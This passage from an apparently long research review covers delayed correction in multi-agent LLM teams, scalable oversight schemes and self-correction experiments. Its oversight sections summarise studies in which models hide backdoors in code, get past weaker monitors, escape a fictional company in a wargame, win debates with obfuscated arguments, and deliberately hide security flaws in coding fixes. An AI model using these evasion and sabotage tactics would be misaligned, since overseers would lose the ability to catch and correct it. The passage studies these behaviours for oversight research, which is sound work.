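Itkin first simulated a network of eight ordinary agents in which the check's push levels off when errors are large. For delays of 1, 2 and 3 rounds, the predicted limits (converted to *k*) are 1, 0.63 and 0.46. Lasting swings began 1.7% above the limit in each case. At a delay of 2, a full swing took 9.4 rounds, against a predicted 9.7. The June version attributes the 1.7% to the levelling off, but the September version says only that the swings began at the predicted limit to within the spacing of the gains tried. The simulation involves no language models and is almost identical to the equation for small errors, so the match confirms the algebra.

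In the next test, agents running on one of six open-weight models debated eight questions about quantities with known answers. In each round, outside code computed a suggestion for each agent by taking its current estimate and subtracting half the error of either that same estimate (*d* = 0) or its estimate from five rounds earlier (*d* = 5). The prompt instructed agents to follow the suggestion and their peers and to use no outside knowledge. The stability limit on the gain is 2 for *d* = 0 and 0.285 for *d* = 5, so the gain of 0.5 used here should be stable without the delay and unstable with it.

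For Qwen3.6-35B, the team's error varied 4.8 times as much at the longer lag as at the shorter one, and the variation increased on all eight questions. It also increased on every question for four other models. In these five models, the error crossed from one side of the truth to the other in 96% to 100% of runs at the longer lag and in at most 4% at the shorter one. For the sixth model, Mistral-Nemo, it crossed in 58% of runs at the longer lag and 0% at the shorter one, and the increase in variation was not statistically significant. The agents didn't follow the formula exactly. When followed exactly, it produced errors of up to 17 on the scale used, while errors in the debates stayed within about 1.

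These debates show that language models can pass on a delayed correction and swing as a result. They don't show that ordinary checking works like this, because the code supplied both the true answer and the rule for approaching it. The analysis also departs from the plan in Itkin's original script, which was to drop runs in which the estimate barely moved. Applying that filter leaves no short-lag runs for two of the five models, so the comparison is impossible for those models.

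In the September revision, Itkin also reports an indexing fault. The code stored each run under a delay one round longer than the real one, so runs labelled 1 and 6 had delays of 0 and 5. The main comparison still holds, because a gain of 0.5 is below the limit for the shorter delay and above the limit for the longer one. But the fault undermines Itkin's June claim that only the combination of small gain and short delay was stable. A gain of 1.5 would be unstable at a delay of 1, where the limit is 1. At the true delay of 0, the limit is 2, and a gain of 1.5 turns an error of 1 into −0.5, then 0.25, and so on towards zero. Itkin also withdrew an analysis that had seemed to recover the theory's coefficients from debate logs, because its scores measured only how well it sorted runs into stable and unstable. No new debates have been run with the corrected code.

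### Delay in ordinary fact-checking

Itkin's first study of factual questions used 30 that Qwen3.6-35B got wrong without help. Three agents debated against a wrong majority while a verifier with the relevant Wikipedia passage sent corrections. With a moderate verifier, about 80% of debates converged on the correct answer. When agents had to adopt every correction in full, about 40% did. With a critic that had no evidence and simply disagreed, none did, and the majority answer changed in 91% of rounds. These results fit the idea that correction can be too strong, but the September version calls them inconclusive because the samples were small and selected, the delay labels were unreliable and the controls did not follow the plan.

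A further 360 debates showed no increase in swings with delay. In June, Itkin explained this by arguing that a factual answer can't overshoot the truth, which would prevent swings. The revision shows that this explanation fails when faulty agents keep pushing toward error. In one example, an error that can't go below zero still cycles through 0, 0, 1, 2, 2, 1 indefinitely.

A larger study in September used 200 questions from each of two test sets, PsiloQA and TruthfulQA. In each debate, three agents faced four peers with fixed wrong answers for 48 rounds. The verifier, another copy of the same Qwen model, responded either immediately or five rounds late. Itkin planned to compare how much the share of wrong agents fluctuated in the second half of each debate, but agents often declined to answer, and a refusal is neither right nor wrong. Depending on how one fills these gaps, the delay could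 have changed the fluctuation by anything from −0.21 to +0.21 on PsiloQA and from −0.14 to +0.13 on TruthfulQA, so the study can't establish whether the delay increased or reduced it.

After seeing earlier results, Itkin chose to analyse refusals as a separate outcome. Fluctuation in the share of clearly wrong answers rose by about 0.003 on PsiloQA and 0.002 on TruthfulQA. The 95% intervals include zero and go no higher than 0.013, while the largest possible fluctuation is 0.5. This is some evidence against a large effect of delay in this set-up, but it comes from one model, and an AI assistant judged many of the answers. The share of right answers didn't clearly change either. The only clear difference was that agents declined 1.2 percentage points fewer TruthfulQA questions at the longer lag.

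Even a precise result would be hard to compare with the theory, because nobody measured the gain of the verifier's messages. Without a value for *k*, the limit can't be used to predict whether these debates should have been stable.

### Whether language models average

The network model also assumes that agents move steadily towards their neighbours' opinions. Yazici, Kayaalp and colleagues (2026), in *Opinion Consensus Formation Among Networked Large Language Models*, tested this with 20 agents running on Gemini 2.0 Flash, which discussed topics such as bitcoin and veganism for 80 rounds. Disagreement shrank exponentially, and its half-life closely matched the value calculated from the network. Under averaging, the final opinion should be a weighted mean of the starting opinions, but this forecast gave the right category (for, neutral or against) only 32% of the time, about as often as guessing.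 Teams drifted against bitcoin and in favour of veganism wherever they started. In Itkin's terms, there was a constant push even though no agent was faulty. The match in speed is also weaker evidence for the model than it seems, because the prompts told agents how much weight to give their own views.

Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, measured the updates directly in eight small models, using 73,080 exchanges in which an agent saw a peer's confidence in a claim. Sometimes the agent's confidence moved away from the peer's, which no form of averaging allows. Dhayalkar then used these measurements to simulate 10,000 agents with no corrector. The network's connectivity explained almost none of the final outcome, and populations based on four of the eight models became confident in false claims. Yazici and colleagues' finding that the network affects speed is compatible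 with this result, because a team's links can determine how fast it agrees without determining what it agrees on.

Other results depend on the model. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation* (2026), DeepSeek V3 agents followed the averaging rule almost perfectly, while Mistral Large agents followed it least closely. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) reports that agents from some model families ended up outside the range of their starting opinions. A team would therefore have to test its own model before relying on Itkin's modes.

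There is some evidence that swings arise even without an outside formula. In the Beer Game, a management exercise, a retailer, wholesaler, distributor and factory each order stock that arrives after a delay. Human players tend to forget what they have already ordered, so they order again while they are out of stock and later receive too much beer. Language-model agents in *Ripple Effect Protocol* (2025) also kept over- and under-reacting, and took more than 10 rounds to settle after a shock in demand. With a different protocol for their messages, the same agents settled within 3 to 4 rounds at 42% lower cost. The messages agents exchange can thus make up for some of the delay.

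Such swings may also have causes other than delay. *Reliability and Effectiveness of Autonomous AI Agents in Supply Chain Management* (2026) found that agents' orders can vary between runs even when demand and stock are the same. The source of the correction can also matter. In a clinical study, a guiding agent made oscillation worse.

The limit on *k* has been proven for the equation, and language-model agents have shown the predicted contrast when code outside them did the correcting. That the limit also applies to ordinary checking by agents is still a hypothesis. To test it, someone would have to measure the gain of a real checker, calculate the delay at which the team should start to oscillate, and then lengthen the delay past that point.

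### Punishment that arrives late

A corrector can also act on conduct, by punishing agents that overstep. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Repression and Emergent Instability in Adaptive Multi-Agent Systems*, models a population in which overstepping pays unless an institution punishes it. Let *x* be the share of agents that overstep, *A* the advantage of doing so, *C* the cost of punishment and *p* the chance of punishment, which rises with the share the institution observed *d* time units ago:

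d*x*/d*t* = *x*(1 − *x*)[*A* − *C* *p*(*x*(*t* − *d*))]

Without delay, the share of agents overstepping settles where the expected punishment equals the advantage. Near that point, the strength of the institution's response, *b*, acts as the gain, and the balance is stable only if *bd* is below π/2. The one-error rule has almost the same limit when delays are long, since *k*(*d* + ½) must be below about π/2. In Itkin's main example, the balance is at 63% of agents overstepping and becomes unstable at a delay of 0.47. A sharper response, in which *p* jumps from low to high over a narrow range, lowers this critical delay. When the delay exceeds the critical value, the share swings between bounds, and Itkin proves that the swings start small for this type of response.

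Itkin then simulated 240 agents in six communities for 500 steps, with 50 runs per setting. Fixed agents chose their conduct at random with constant odds. Reactive agents followed a threshold rule based on the current alarm, with no memory. Learning agents kept running estimates of how well each kind of conduct had paid. The table gives the share of runs in which the most extreme conduct spread to over 40% of agents at some point in the second half:

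| Delay in steps | Fixed | Reactive | Learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 0% | 10% |
| 4 | 0% | 80% | 18% |
| 8 | 0% | 96% | 32% |
| 14 | 0% | 96% | 50% |
| 20 | 0% | 96% | 66% |

Reactive agents all escalate when the alarm is low. By the time the institution responds, the alarm is high and the agents are already backing down, and the cycle starts again. Most of the change came between a delay of 2, where 90% of runs were stable, and a delay of 3, where 62% crossed the threshold. Fixed agents ignore the alarm, so they can't take part in this cycle.

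Itkin concludes that memory of past punishment damps the swings. Learning agents crossed the threshold less often than reactive ones at every delay of 4 or more, but with no delay only about 42% of their runs were stable, compared with all of the reactive agents' runs. The learning agents also acted at random 8% of the time, which tends to break up synchronised swings, so the experiment doesn't show that memory accounts for the whole benefit. If memory does help, the fresh starts that Cursor uses against drift may have a drawback, because an agent that starts afresh loses its record of past corrections.

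When the institution also learned, still using the same late information, the share of runs over the threshold fell from 32% to 20%, but this difference could be due to chance. All the agents in this model are simple programs that respond to a single alarm, and Itkin tried only one reactive rule. The simulation shows that delay can cause such swings, but it does not estimate how often language-model agents would produce them.

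### A budget for stability

Delay is one of several things that can destabilise an agent. Eslami and Yu (2026), in *A Control-Theoretic Foundation for Agentic Systems*, consider an AI agent that controls a physical system, such as a vehicle, and can change its own settings, strategy, workflow and goals as it runs. They give a condition under which the system still returns to its target:

*γ* > *L*₁*ρ* + *L*₂*η* + *βτ* + ln *ν*₁/*T*₁ + ln *ν*₂/*T*₂

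On the left, *γ* is the rate at which the system would recover if the agent changed nothing and responded instantly. The first three terms on the right are the reductions in that rate from adapting settings at rate *ρ*, revising goals and design at rate *η* (unrelated to the *η* in Itkin's network), and responding with a total delay *τ*. The last two are the reductions from switching strategies and rearranging the workflow, where *T*₁ and *T*₂ are the average times between changes and *ν*₁ and *ν*₂ limit the setback from each change. The other symbols convert each quantity into a reduction in the recovery rate. Eslami and Yu call this a stability budget because every term on the right uses up part of the same *γ*.

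In the stable example, the budget *γ* is 0.609. Adaptation uses 0.120, delay 0.075 and switching every four seconds 0.197, which leaves 0.217. If the delay rose from 0.03 to 0.12 seconds, it would use 0.300, and the total would slightly exceed the budget. Switching every five seconds would bring the total back within the limit. This is a reason to have slow agents change course less often, much as the checker with old readings did better by waiting.

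The condition is sufficient but not necessary, so a system that exceeds its budget may still be stable. Eslami and Yu nevertheless describe the sign of the remaining margin as a reliable early warning of instability. Their evidence is a simulation in which the stable case converged and an unstable case diverged. The unstable case used almost nine times its budget, so the simulation is weak evidence about systems near the limit. With no delay or adaptation, the condition requires at least 1.30 seconds between switches. The paper gives the simulated boundary as about 1.2 seconds in one place and 1.35 in another.

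The simulated system had two variables and known equations, but Eslami and Yu acknowledge that the constants would be hard to estimate for a language model. The framework also covers only one agent. In a team, one agent might control how fast settings change and another how often the plan changes, so neither could check the budget alone. Eslami and Yu suggest that agents could share a budget or answer to a supervisor that enforces it, but they leave the mathematics for such teams to future work.

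## Theory and tests of oversight repeated over many rounds

A correction loop needs a corrector that can recognise errors. People lose that ability when agents produce work too long or too specialised for them to judge. Scalable oversight refers to methods by which a weaker overseer supervises a stronger system. Three proposals from 2018 would use AI to strengthen the human overseer, round after round, as the agents improve.

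### Three ways to build up an overseer

*Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts* (Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei, 2018) proposed iterated amplification. A person splits a hard question into subquestions, several copies of an agent answer them, and the person combines the answers. For example, if the person wants to compare two designs for a transit system, copies of the agent might estimate costs and passenger numbers, and the person would decide how to weigh them. The agent is then trained to give the combined answer directly, and the improved agent helps with harder questions in the next round.

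The agent learns to imitate the combined answers. If a wrong sub-answer makes a combined answer wrong, the agent learns the mistake and carries it into the next round. The method is meant for questions that have no answer key, so nothing outside the loop marks the answer as wrong.

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on five kinds of artificial problem, such as tracking where an item ends up after many repeats of the same shuffle. A short program stood in for the person. The agent learned almost as fast as one trained on the correct answers, but accuracy fell a little at each level of difficulty, because a right answer at one level depends on several right answers from the level below. The program also received correct answers to the simplest questions, a form of external evidence that many real tasks lack. The researchers generated the training examples with an average of the agent's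 recent versions instead of the latest one, which seemed to make training more stable. Averaging resembles lowering the gain in a feedback loop, since a sudden change in the agent affects its training data only gradually.

Christiano has argued that each round must restore the reliability it loses. Suppose an answer combines ten sub-answers, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, and any wrong sub-answer makes the combined answer wrong. The combined answer is then wrong 9.6% of the time. If the agent learns to answer no better than that, the next round's answers are wrong 63% of the time. Christiano proposes having three copies of the agent suggest answers and vote. If copies fail independently and two good ones always outvote a bad one, the vote is wrong only 0.03% of the time. An answer that combines ten such votes is wrong 0.3% of the time, below the original 1%.

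This works only if the agent is already reliable. In the example, voting no longer makes up for the added errors once the agent is wrong more than about 3.5% of the time. Copies of one model are also likely to fail on the same questions. When most copies are wrong, a vote makes the wrong answer more likely. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* (2020) describes a further safeguard, in which the person and the copies inspect the agent itself whenever training changes it.

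*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) describes a debate in which two opposing agents each answer a question and then take turns making short statements. A human judge picks the agent that gave the most true and useful information. If one agent recommends a holiday in Bali, the other may object that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time, and the first may reply that an express service takes two weeks. The judge has to assess only the last disputed point.

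During training, both agents are rewarded according to the verdict, and one agent's gain equals the other's loss. A mistaken verdict rewards a misleading argument, so training makes such arguments more common in later debates. Teams also use debate without training, just to improve an answer.

The scheme depends on the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie. Irving and colleagues proved that, with perfect debaters, a judge with little time could settle any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. In their small experiment with images of handwritten digits, a program that saw six pixels of each image identified 59.4% of the digits by itself and 88.9% when two debating agents chose the pixels. The agents could not falsify the pixels.

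*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) describes recursive reward modelling. A person rates an agent's work, a reward model learns to predict the ratings, and the agent trains to score well with that model. The agent then helps the person rate the work of a more capable agent. If the more capable agent writes novels, for example, the assisting agents might summarise the plot and check the grammar.

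Each new agent's score therefore depends on a person's opinion, which depends in turn on an earlier agent's report. If the plot summary leaves out a contradiction, the person rates the novel too highly, the reward model learns the mistake, and the new agent is not trained to avoid contradictions. Leike and colleagues leave open whether such mistakes grow from round to round or could be reduced during training, for instance by using several assistants or by training agents to look for them. They warn that agents learn to exploit a reward model that no longer receives new human ratings, so the person has to keep rating throughout training.

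### More steps or smaller gaps

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, estimated how far a weaker overseer can reach. They treat supervision as a game between a Guard, which tries to prevent misconduct, and a Houdini, which tries to get away with it. They rate both on the Elo scale, which comes from chess and turns the difference between two ratings into a chance of winning:

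Guard's chance of winning = 1/(1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

Here *G* is the Guard's rating and *H* is the Houdini's. The Guard has a 50% chance of winning when the ratings are equal and about a 9% chance when its rating is 400 points lower.

Each model has a general rating, based on people's votes comparing chatbots' answers, and separate ratings as Guard and as Houdini in each game. Engels and colleagues assume that skill at a game stays flat until a model has enough general ability to play, then rises linearly with that ability and levels off. The slopes differ between games and between the two roles, so the same gap in general ability can be a severe handicap for the Guard in one game and harmless in another.

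In nested oversight, a trusted Guard supervises a somewhat stronger model. If the Guard succeeds, that model becomes the Guard for an even stronger one. Every step must succeed, so the chance of overall success is the product of the chances at each step, as in a pipeline of agents.

Suppose the target model is 400 points above the first Guard in general ability, and each point of general ability adds one point of skill in both roles. Suppose also that the game favours the Guard, which has a 400-point advantage over a Houdini of equal general ability. The formula then gives:

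| Steps | Gap in general ability at each step | Guard's chance at each step | Chance that all steps succeed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 50.0% | 50.0% |
| 2 | 200 | 76.0% | 57.7% |
| 3 | 133 | 82.3% | 55.7% |
| 4 | 100 | 84.9% | 52.0% |
| 10 | 40 | 88.8% | 30.6% |

Two steps are best. Smaller steps help less and less, because even a Guard supervising a model of equal ability wins only 91% of the time in this game, and each extra step is another chance to fail. If the Guard had no built-in advantage, one step would succeed 9% of the time and two steps only 6%. Engels and colleagues found more generally that splitting the gap helps when the game favours the Guard, while a single step is best when it favours the Houdini.

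The model leaves out repair. A failure at any step counts as a failure of the whole chain, whereas a real overseer might discover that a trusted AI model had fooled it and go back a step. If repair is impossible and the overseer must succeed again at regular intervals, even small risks add up. With a 99% chance of success each time, the chance of avoiding failure falls to half after 69 rounds.

### What the games measured

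Engels and colleagues used games between language models to fit the slopes, then calculated the chance of success across a 400-point gap with the best number of steps:

| Game | The Guard's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|
| Debate | Judge which of two debaters is right | 51.7% |
| Mafia | Find the one impostor among six players | 13.5% |
| Backdoor Code | Detect a fault hidden in a program | 10.0% |
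| Wargames | Stop an AI from escaping from a fictional company | 9.4% |

A judge who flipped a coin would be right 50% of the time, so the figure for Debate is much less impressive than it looks. All four figures are forecasts, because the researchers ran only single-step games. The strongest and weakest models they used were 274 points apart, so a chain spanning 400 points has to include models outside that range. The forecasts assume that skill keeps rising in a straight line beyond that range and that the steps are independent.

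Games have a known winner and are easy to repeat, so they are useful for studying how oversight changes as models improve. In Debate, more capable models were better judges but no more persuasive as debaters, which is encouraging for oversight. In Backdoor Code, greater ability helped the Houdinis, which write backdoors, more than the Guards, which try to detect them. This was only because stronger models more often wrote a backdoor that worked, and their working backdoors were no harder to detect.

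The success rates are a poor guide to real supervision. They depend on the rules, such as the number of impostors in Mafia, and the models deceived because they were prompted to. In Wargames, another language model decided whether the AI had escaped. Describing an escape in a story is also much easier than carrying one out.

### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

Tests with people cast doubt on the claim that lies are easier to refute than to tell. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano describe debates in which people argued about physics problems before human judges. New rules dealt with evasive and ambiguous answers, but a dishonest debater could still build a long argument containing a flaw that neither side could locate. Barnes and Christiano call this the obfuscated arguments problem.

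They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large number used in cryptography. A quick test proves that the number has smaller factors without finding any. A dishonest debater can still claim that it has none below some value X and none above it. At least one of these claims must be false, but the honest debater can't tell which without finding a factor, and no known method can do that in a practical amount of time. Dividing the ranges further doesn't help, because almost every range small enough for the judge to check contains no factor.

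A correct argument with thousands of steps can look the same to the judge, because one debater vouches for it, the other insists it has a mistake somewhere, and every step the judge checks is fine. Barnes and Christiano concede that a judge could learn to reject the RSA argument, but they could build less obvious ones for all the physics questions they studied. They conclude that debate is trustworthy only for arguments that are short enough to search for flaws or robust enough to hold up despite a few. They expect a similar limit for iterated amplification, which also combines many sub-answers that nobody checks together.

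The 2018 proof avoids the problem by assuming debaters with unlimited computing power. *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2023) presents rules under which an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation. But under these rules the debaters have to write out the whole argument, so they lose the advantage of examining only one disputed part.

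*Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) restores that advantage by giving the two agents different jobs. The prover answers the question and splits its argument into subclaims, and the estimator gives each subclaim a probability of being true. The prover then picks one subclaim and asserts that its probability is too high, too low or about right. They repeat the process on that subclaim until they reach one simple enough for a person to judge. In each round, the prover earns a reward for correctly predicting the direction of the estimator's error, and the reward grows with the size of the error.

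Suppose one of ten subclaims is false and neither agent can find it. The estimator can give each a 90% chance of being true. The prover will probably pick a true one, whose estimate is off by only 10 percentage points. If the prover hides the flaw again in the next round, the error shrinks to 1 percentage point. The honest estimator no longer has to find the flaw, and the prover gains little by hiding it.

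Brown-Cohen and colleagues proved that an estimator can limit a dishonest prover's average reward in this way for any argument. An honest prover can do better only if it knows the answer to every subclaim it raises and its argument is stable. Stability is measured by a number *ρ*, such that if each subclaim has at most a chance *ε* of being wrong, the conclusion has at most a chance *ρε* of being wrong. When two-thirds of studies find that a drug works, the conclusion that most studies find this has a *ρ* of 4, however many studies there are, whereas a proof in which all 100 steps must be right has a *ρ* of 100.

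The protocol rejects correct but unstable arguments because it can't distinguish them from false ones. Rejecting them is safer than accepting false ones, but it rules out many long proofs and plans in which every step matters.

The amount of computation may be a bigger obstacle. In the proof, the limit on the estimator's work grows more than eightfold for each extra subclaim per round, so the prover can make only a few at a time. The honest prover's guaranteed reward also shrinks by a factor of *ρ* with each level of the argument. With a *ρ* of 4 and five levels, it is 1/4,096. To keep a dishonest prover's reward below that, the estimator needs matching precision, which multiplies the limit on its work by almost 17 million. A practical method might need far less computation, but the paper offers proofs and no trials with language models. An early version defined stability incorrectly, which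 invalidated its main theorem until three of the authors repaired it.

### Overseers who expect the model to be right

These proofs assume that the person who settles the last question answers it correctly. A correct answer is less likely if the person already trusts the model. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) asked 192 people to answer four questions each, on medicine, two areas of law and the grammar of Lojban, an invented language. Participants first guessed alone and then questioned a language model, knowing that it was right most of the time. For each person, the model's own answer was right on three questions and wrong on one.

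Talking to the model raised people's accuracy from about 55% to 71%, but accepting its answer every time would have given them 75%. When the model was wrong, 72 of the 192 participants still reached the right answer, a correction rate of 38%. Together with the overall accuracy, this implies that they rejected about 18% of the model's right answers, which is their corruption rate. Their correction rate was therefore only about twice their corruption rate, and it had to be three times as high to match the model's 75%. The required ratio rises with the model's accuracy, so deferring to the model becomes harder to beat as models improve.

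Half the participants first read the model's arguments for both possible answers. This made them less inclined to follow the model, and they were right more often when it was wrong. Their overall accuracy was 73%, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference in improvement could be due to chance. Their stated confidence was also a worse indicator of whether they were right. Seeing both sides may therefore help most where missing an error does much more harm than raising a false alarm.

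In another study in the same paper, participants researched a model's long answers online and became more confident in them, including the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues also re-examined earlier experiments in which people working with a model had outperformed both people and models working alone. Part of that success probably came from people knowing facts the model didn't, an advantage that shrinks as models learn more.

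### Adjusting caution after each outcome

If overseers can't judge reliably how far to trust an agent, a loop can set the level of caution from results. In the method of Overman and Bayati (2026), in *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight*, an agent proposes several actions, including a safe default, and rates how useful each would be. Weaker overseers then score every action. The penalty for an action is the total amount by which their scores for it differ from their scores for the default. The system chooses the action with the highest value of

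usefulness − *λ* × penalty

where *λ* is the level of caution. After each action, *λ* changes by a fixed step size times (*ℓ* − *α*), where *ℓ* is 1 for a violation and 0 otherwise, and *α* is the rate of violations the designer will accept. With a step size of 0.3 and an *α* of 5%, a violation raises *λ* by 0.285 and a safe action lowers it by 0.015, so it takes 19 safe actions to cancel one violation.

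Overman and Bayati proved that the average rate of violations ends up no higher than *α*, even if an adversary chooses the situations. The proof requires that the default be safe and that the overseers' scores for every other action differ from their scores for the default. If news of violations arrives late, the guarantee weakens only slightly. A delay of five rounds adds at most 1.7 percentage points to the limit over 300 rounds. The guarantee covers only the average, so caution could still swing between too strict and too lax, which is consistent with the models in which delay causes swings.

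To test the method, Overman and Bayati had a coding agent, Claude Sonnet 4.6, write three fixes for each of 300 real software problems. Half the time, they told it to hide a security flaw in the most thorough fix. The scores came from ten reviews by a weaker model, Claude Haiku 4.5. With a target of 5% sabotage, the system chose a sabotaged fix 5.0% of the time and solved 14.3% of the problems. That was only seven more problems than the safe default of always choosing the least thorough fix, which solved 12.0% with no sabotage. Always choosing the most thorough fix solved 29.0%, but 55.0% of the chosen fixes were sabotaged. When the share of sabotaged fixes jumped from 20% to 80% partway through, the rate at which the system chose them stayed within about two percentage points of the target.

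The method also worked when one action affected the next. In a text adventure of 100 steps, with the target set at 10%, the rate of avoidable ethical violations was 10.9%, compared with 21.5% without oversight. The agent kept about 90% of its score.

Both experiments ran for many rounds, but the overseers stayed the same. Engels and colleagues tested only single steps of nested oversight. Christiano and colleagues ran repeated rounds, but used artificial problems and a program in place of a person. None of these studies tested a chain of language models in which each supervised model became the next supervisor.

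The loop also requires feedback about violations after they occur. Overman and Bayati knew which fixes contained a flaw because they had ordered the sabotage, but a company might never discover a well-hidden flaw, and the loop would then count the fix as safe and become less cautious. Even with perfect information, the 5% target let through 15 sabotaged fixes in 300. Overman and Bayati therefore recommend monitoring individual actions separately where a single failure could be catastrophic.

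## Experiments on repeated revision of answers and instructions

When a language model revises its own work, it usually gets no information about which of its outputs were wrong, unlike in Overman and Bayati's loop. Since 2023, researchers have tested how well models revise without this information and how much they improve with it.

### The early methods and their first test

Results from three methods published in 2023 suggested that language models could correct themselves. In Self-Refine, a model writes an answer, criticises it and rewrites it. In Reflexion, an agent writes a note about what went wrong in one attempt and reads it before the next. In multi-agent debate, several copies of a model read each other's answers and then answer again.

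Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, traced much of the improvement to other causes. The tests of Reflexion had used an answer key to stop the loop once an answer was right. With the key, GPT-4 went from 191 to 195 right answers on 200 school maths problems. Its score could not fall, because the 191 answers that were already right were never revised. Without the key, it fell to 183, the drop that Reitich analysed, and then to 178 after a second round of revision. The contrast was larger for GPT-3.5 on multiple-choice questions about everyday knowledge, where accuracy rose from 75.8% to 89.7% with the key and fell to 38.1% after one round without it. Part of the gain with the key requires no skill, because a model told that its choice was wrong has fewer options left.

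Debate raised accuracy on school maths problems from 76.7% with a single answer to 83.0%, but it used nine answers per problem. A majority vote among nine independent answers reached 88.2%. In Self-Refine's test on a constrained writing task, the feedback prompt contained fuller instructions than the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the full instructions in the first prompt, the first drafts scored 81.8 and revision lowered the score to 75.1.

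*Learning From Mistakes Makes LLM Better Reasoner* (2023) reported that GPT-4 corrected 8.0% of its own wrong solutions to a set of maths problems and 37.5% of those written by the weaker LLaMA-2-70B. The problems GPT-4 got wrong were harder, so the difference doesn't show that a model is especially bad at recognising its own errors.

### Newer models without outside help

Researchers use the term "intrinsic self-correction" for revision without outside information. *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (2026) explains that it needs separate tests because a gain made with search results or test runs doesn't show that a model can recognise its own mistakes.

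Newer models still give mixed results. Zhang compared accuracy before and after revision in 82 combinations of model and task. Revision lowered accuracy in 20 of 28 cases on reading questions, 10 of 28 on school maths and 9 of 26 on questions about cause and effect. Zhang also gave 11 models five differently worded instructions to reconsider their answers to the reading questions. All five lowered average accuracy. A neutral instruction lowered it least, and instructions that pushed harder for a change made models abandon more right answers than they corrected wrong ones.

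In *Reflection or Re-Generation?*, Tao, Friedland and colleagues (2026) compared revising an answer with answering again without seeing the first answer, because a second answer can differ from the first by chance. They ran each condition ten times on 709 four-choice maths questions. Four of five models were about equally accurate in both conditions. The fifth, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 80.9% when revising and 82.9% when answering afresh. On a second task, the models predicted a film reviewer's score out of ten, and revision increased the squared error of all five by 8% to 29%. Two newer models, GPT-5-mini and GPT-5.2, lost 0.4 and 1.1 percentage points on the maths questions when they revised.

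Paid annotators who followed the same procedure improved from 83% to 88% on the maths questions. They also improved on the film scores, where they had more room to improve because they started with a larger error than any of the models. The procedure may have put the models at a disadvantage, because it presented the earlier answer as another annotator's and asked the reader to agree or disagree, which invites changes. With a neutral prompt, the models still got worse on film scores, but by less.

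Tao and colleagues argue that a model can't become more certain of the right answer by rereading its own work, since that adds no information. But in their own data, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 54.8% on questions about the order of events when revising and 53.0% when answering afresh. That gain is statistically significant, although they write that no model achieved one. Llama-3.1-8B improved much more in Zhang's study, by 25.5 points. A second pass adds computation even when it adds no facts, and this can be enough to fix a slip, so unaided revision is unreliable but sometimes useful.

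### Finding an error and fixing it

A model that revises its work has to notice which answers are wrong and then produce better ones. Tao and colleagues measured the two abilities separately. On the maths questions, models changed wrong answers 3 to 21 times as often as right ones, so they could detect some errors, but their accuracy barely changed. When most answers are already right, changing even a small share of them can cancel the gains from correcting wrong ones, and some changes to wrong answers only replace one mistake with another.

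Some models hardly detect errors. In one of Zhang's runs, OLMo-3-7B solved 533 of 1,319 school maths problems, then decided whether to keep or change each answer. It explicitly approved 869 answers, so at least 336 of the approved answers were wrong.

Tao and colleagues then told each model whether its answer was right, without revealing the correct answer, so the model no longer had to detect its own errors. A model that ruled out its wrong choice and guessed among the other three would correct 33.3% of its errors.

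| Model | Right at first | Gain over unaided revision | Wrong answers repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral Large | 75.0% | 3.5 points | 17.1% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 77.6% | 5.9 points | 16.8% |
| GPT-4o | 80.1% | 7.4 points | 33.4% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 82.9% | 6.5 points | 37.2% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94.8% | 1.1 points | 41.3% |

Only Claude and DeepSeek-R1 did better than guessing, and Mistral and Llama did much worse. Much of the gain came from leaving right answers alone, which the models did at least 97% of the time when feedback showed that the answers were right. DeepSeek-R1 corrected the largest share of its errors but gained the least because it had few to correct. In a team of agents, feedback that only marks work as wrong may therefore protect good work more than it helps repair errors.

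Other measurements of detection are harder to interpret. In *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, GPT-3.5 flagged 82% of its wrong maths solutions and fixed 27%, while Claude 3 Haiku flagged 10% and fixed 29%. These are old models, and the test used only wrong solutions, so a model that called everything wrong would have scored 100% on detection. Hints about where the error was hurt the results of GPT-3.5 and Claude. The paper states that hints hurt all three models tested, but DeepSeek fixed eight of 30 errors with a hint and five without. The hints were the models' own guesses, so a bad hint may have sent a model to the wrong step.

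Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, went further and gave models complete and correct feedback. The tasks were to write texts that met strict rules, such as an exact number of words. After each draft, a program listed every remaining violation, and the model had up to eight revisions. Across 19 models, average success ranged from 17.4% to 99.8%. The table shows a selection:

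| Model | Exact length | Required words and positions | Combined sentence rules | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 99.6% | 99.8% | 100.0% | 99.8% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 99.0% | 98.8% | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 79.4% | 50.8% | 97.3% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3 32B | 30.0% | 40.2% | 97.9% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3 1.7B | 1.5% | 24.2% | 26.5% | 17.4% |

The strongest models can act on exact feedback almost every time, at least on short texts with rules that a program can check. Among the other models, Llama 3.1 8B did better than a Qwen model four times as large, so size doesn't explain their ranking. Better first drafts don't explain it either. When Llama and three other models of moderate size revised the same drafts to an exact length, Llama's success rate was 42 to 77 percentage points higher than the others'.

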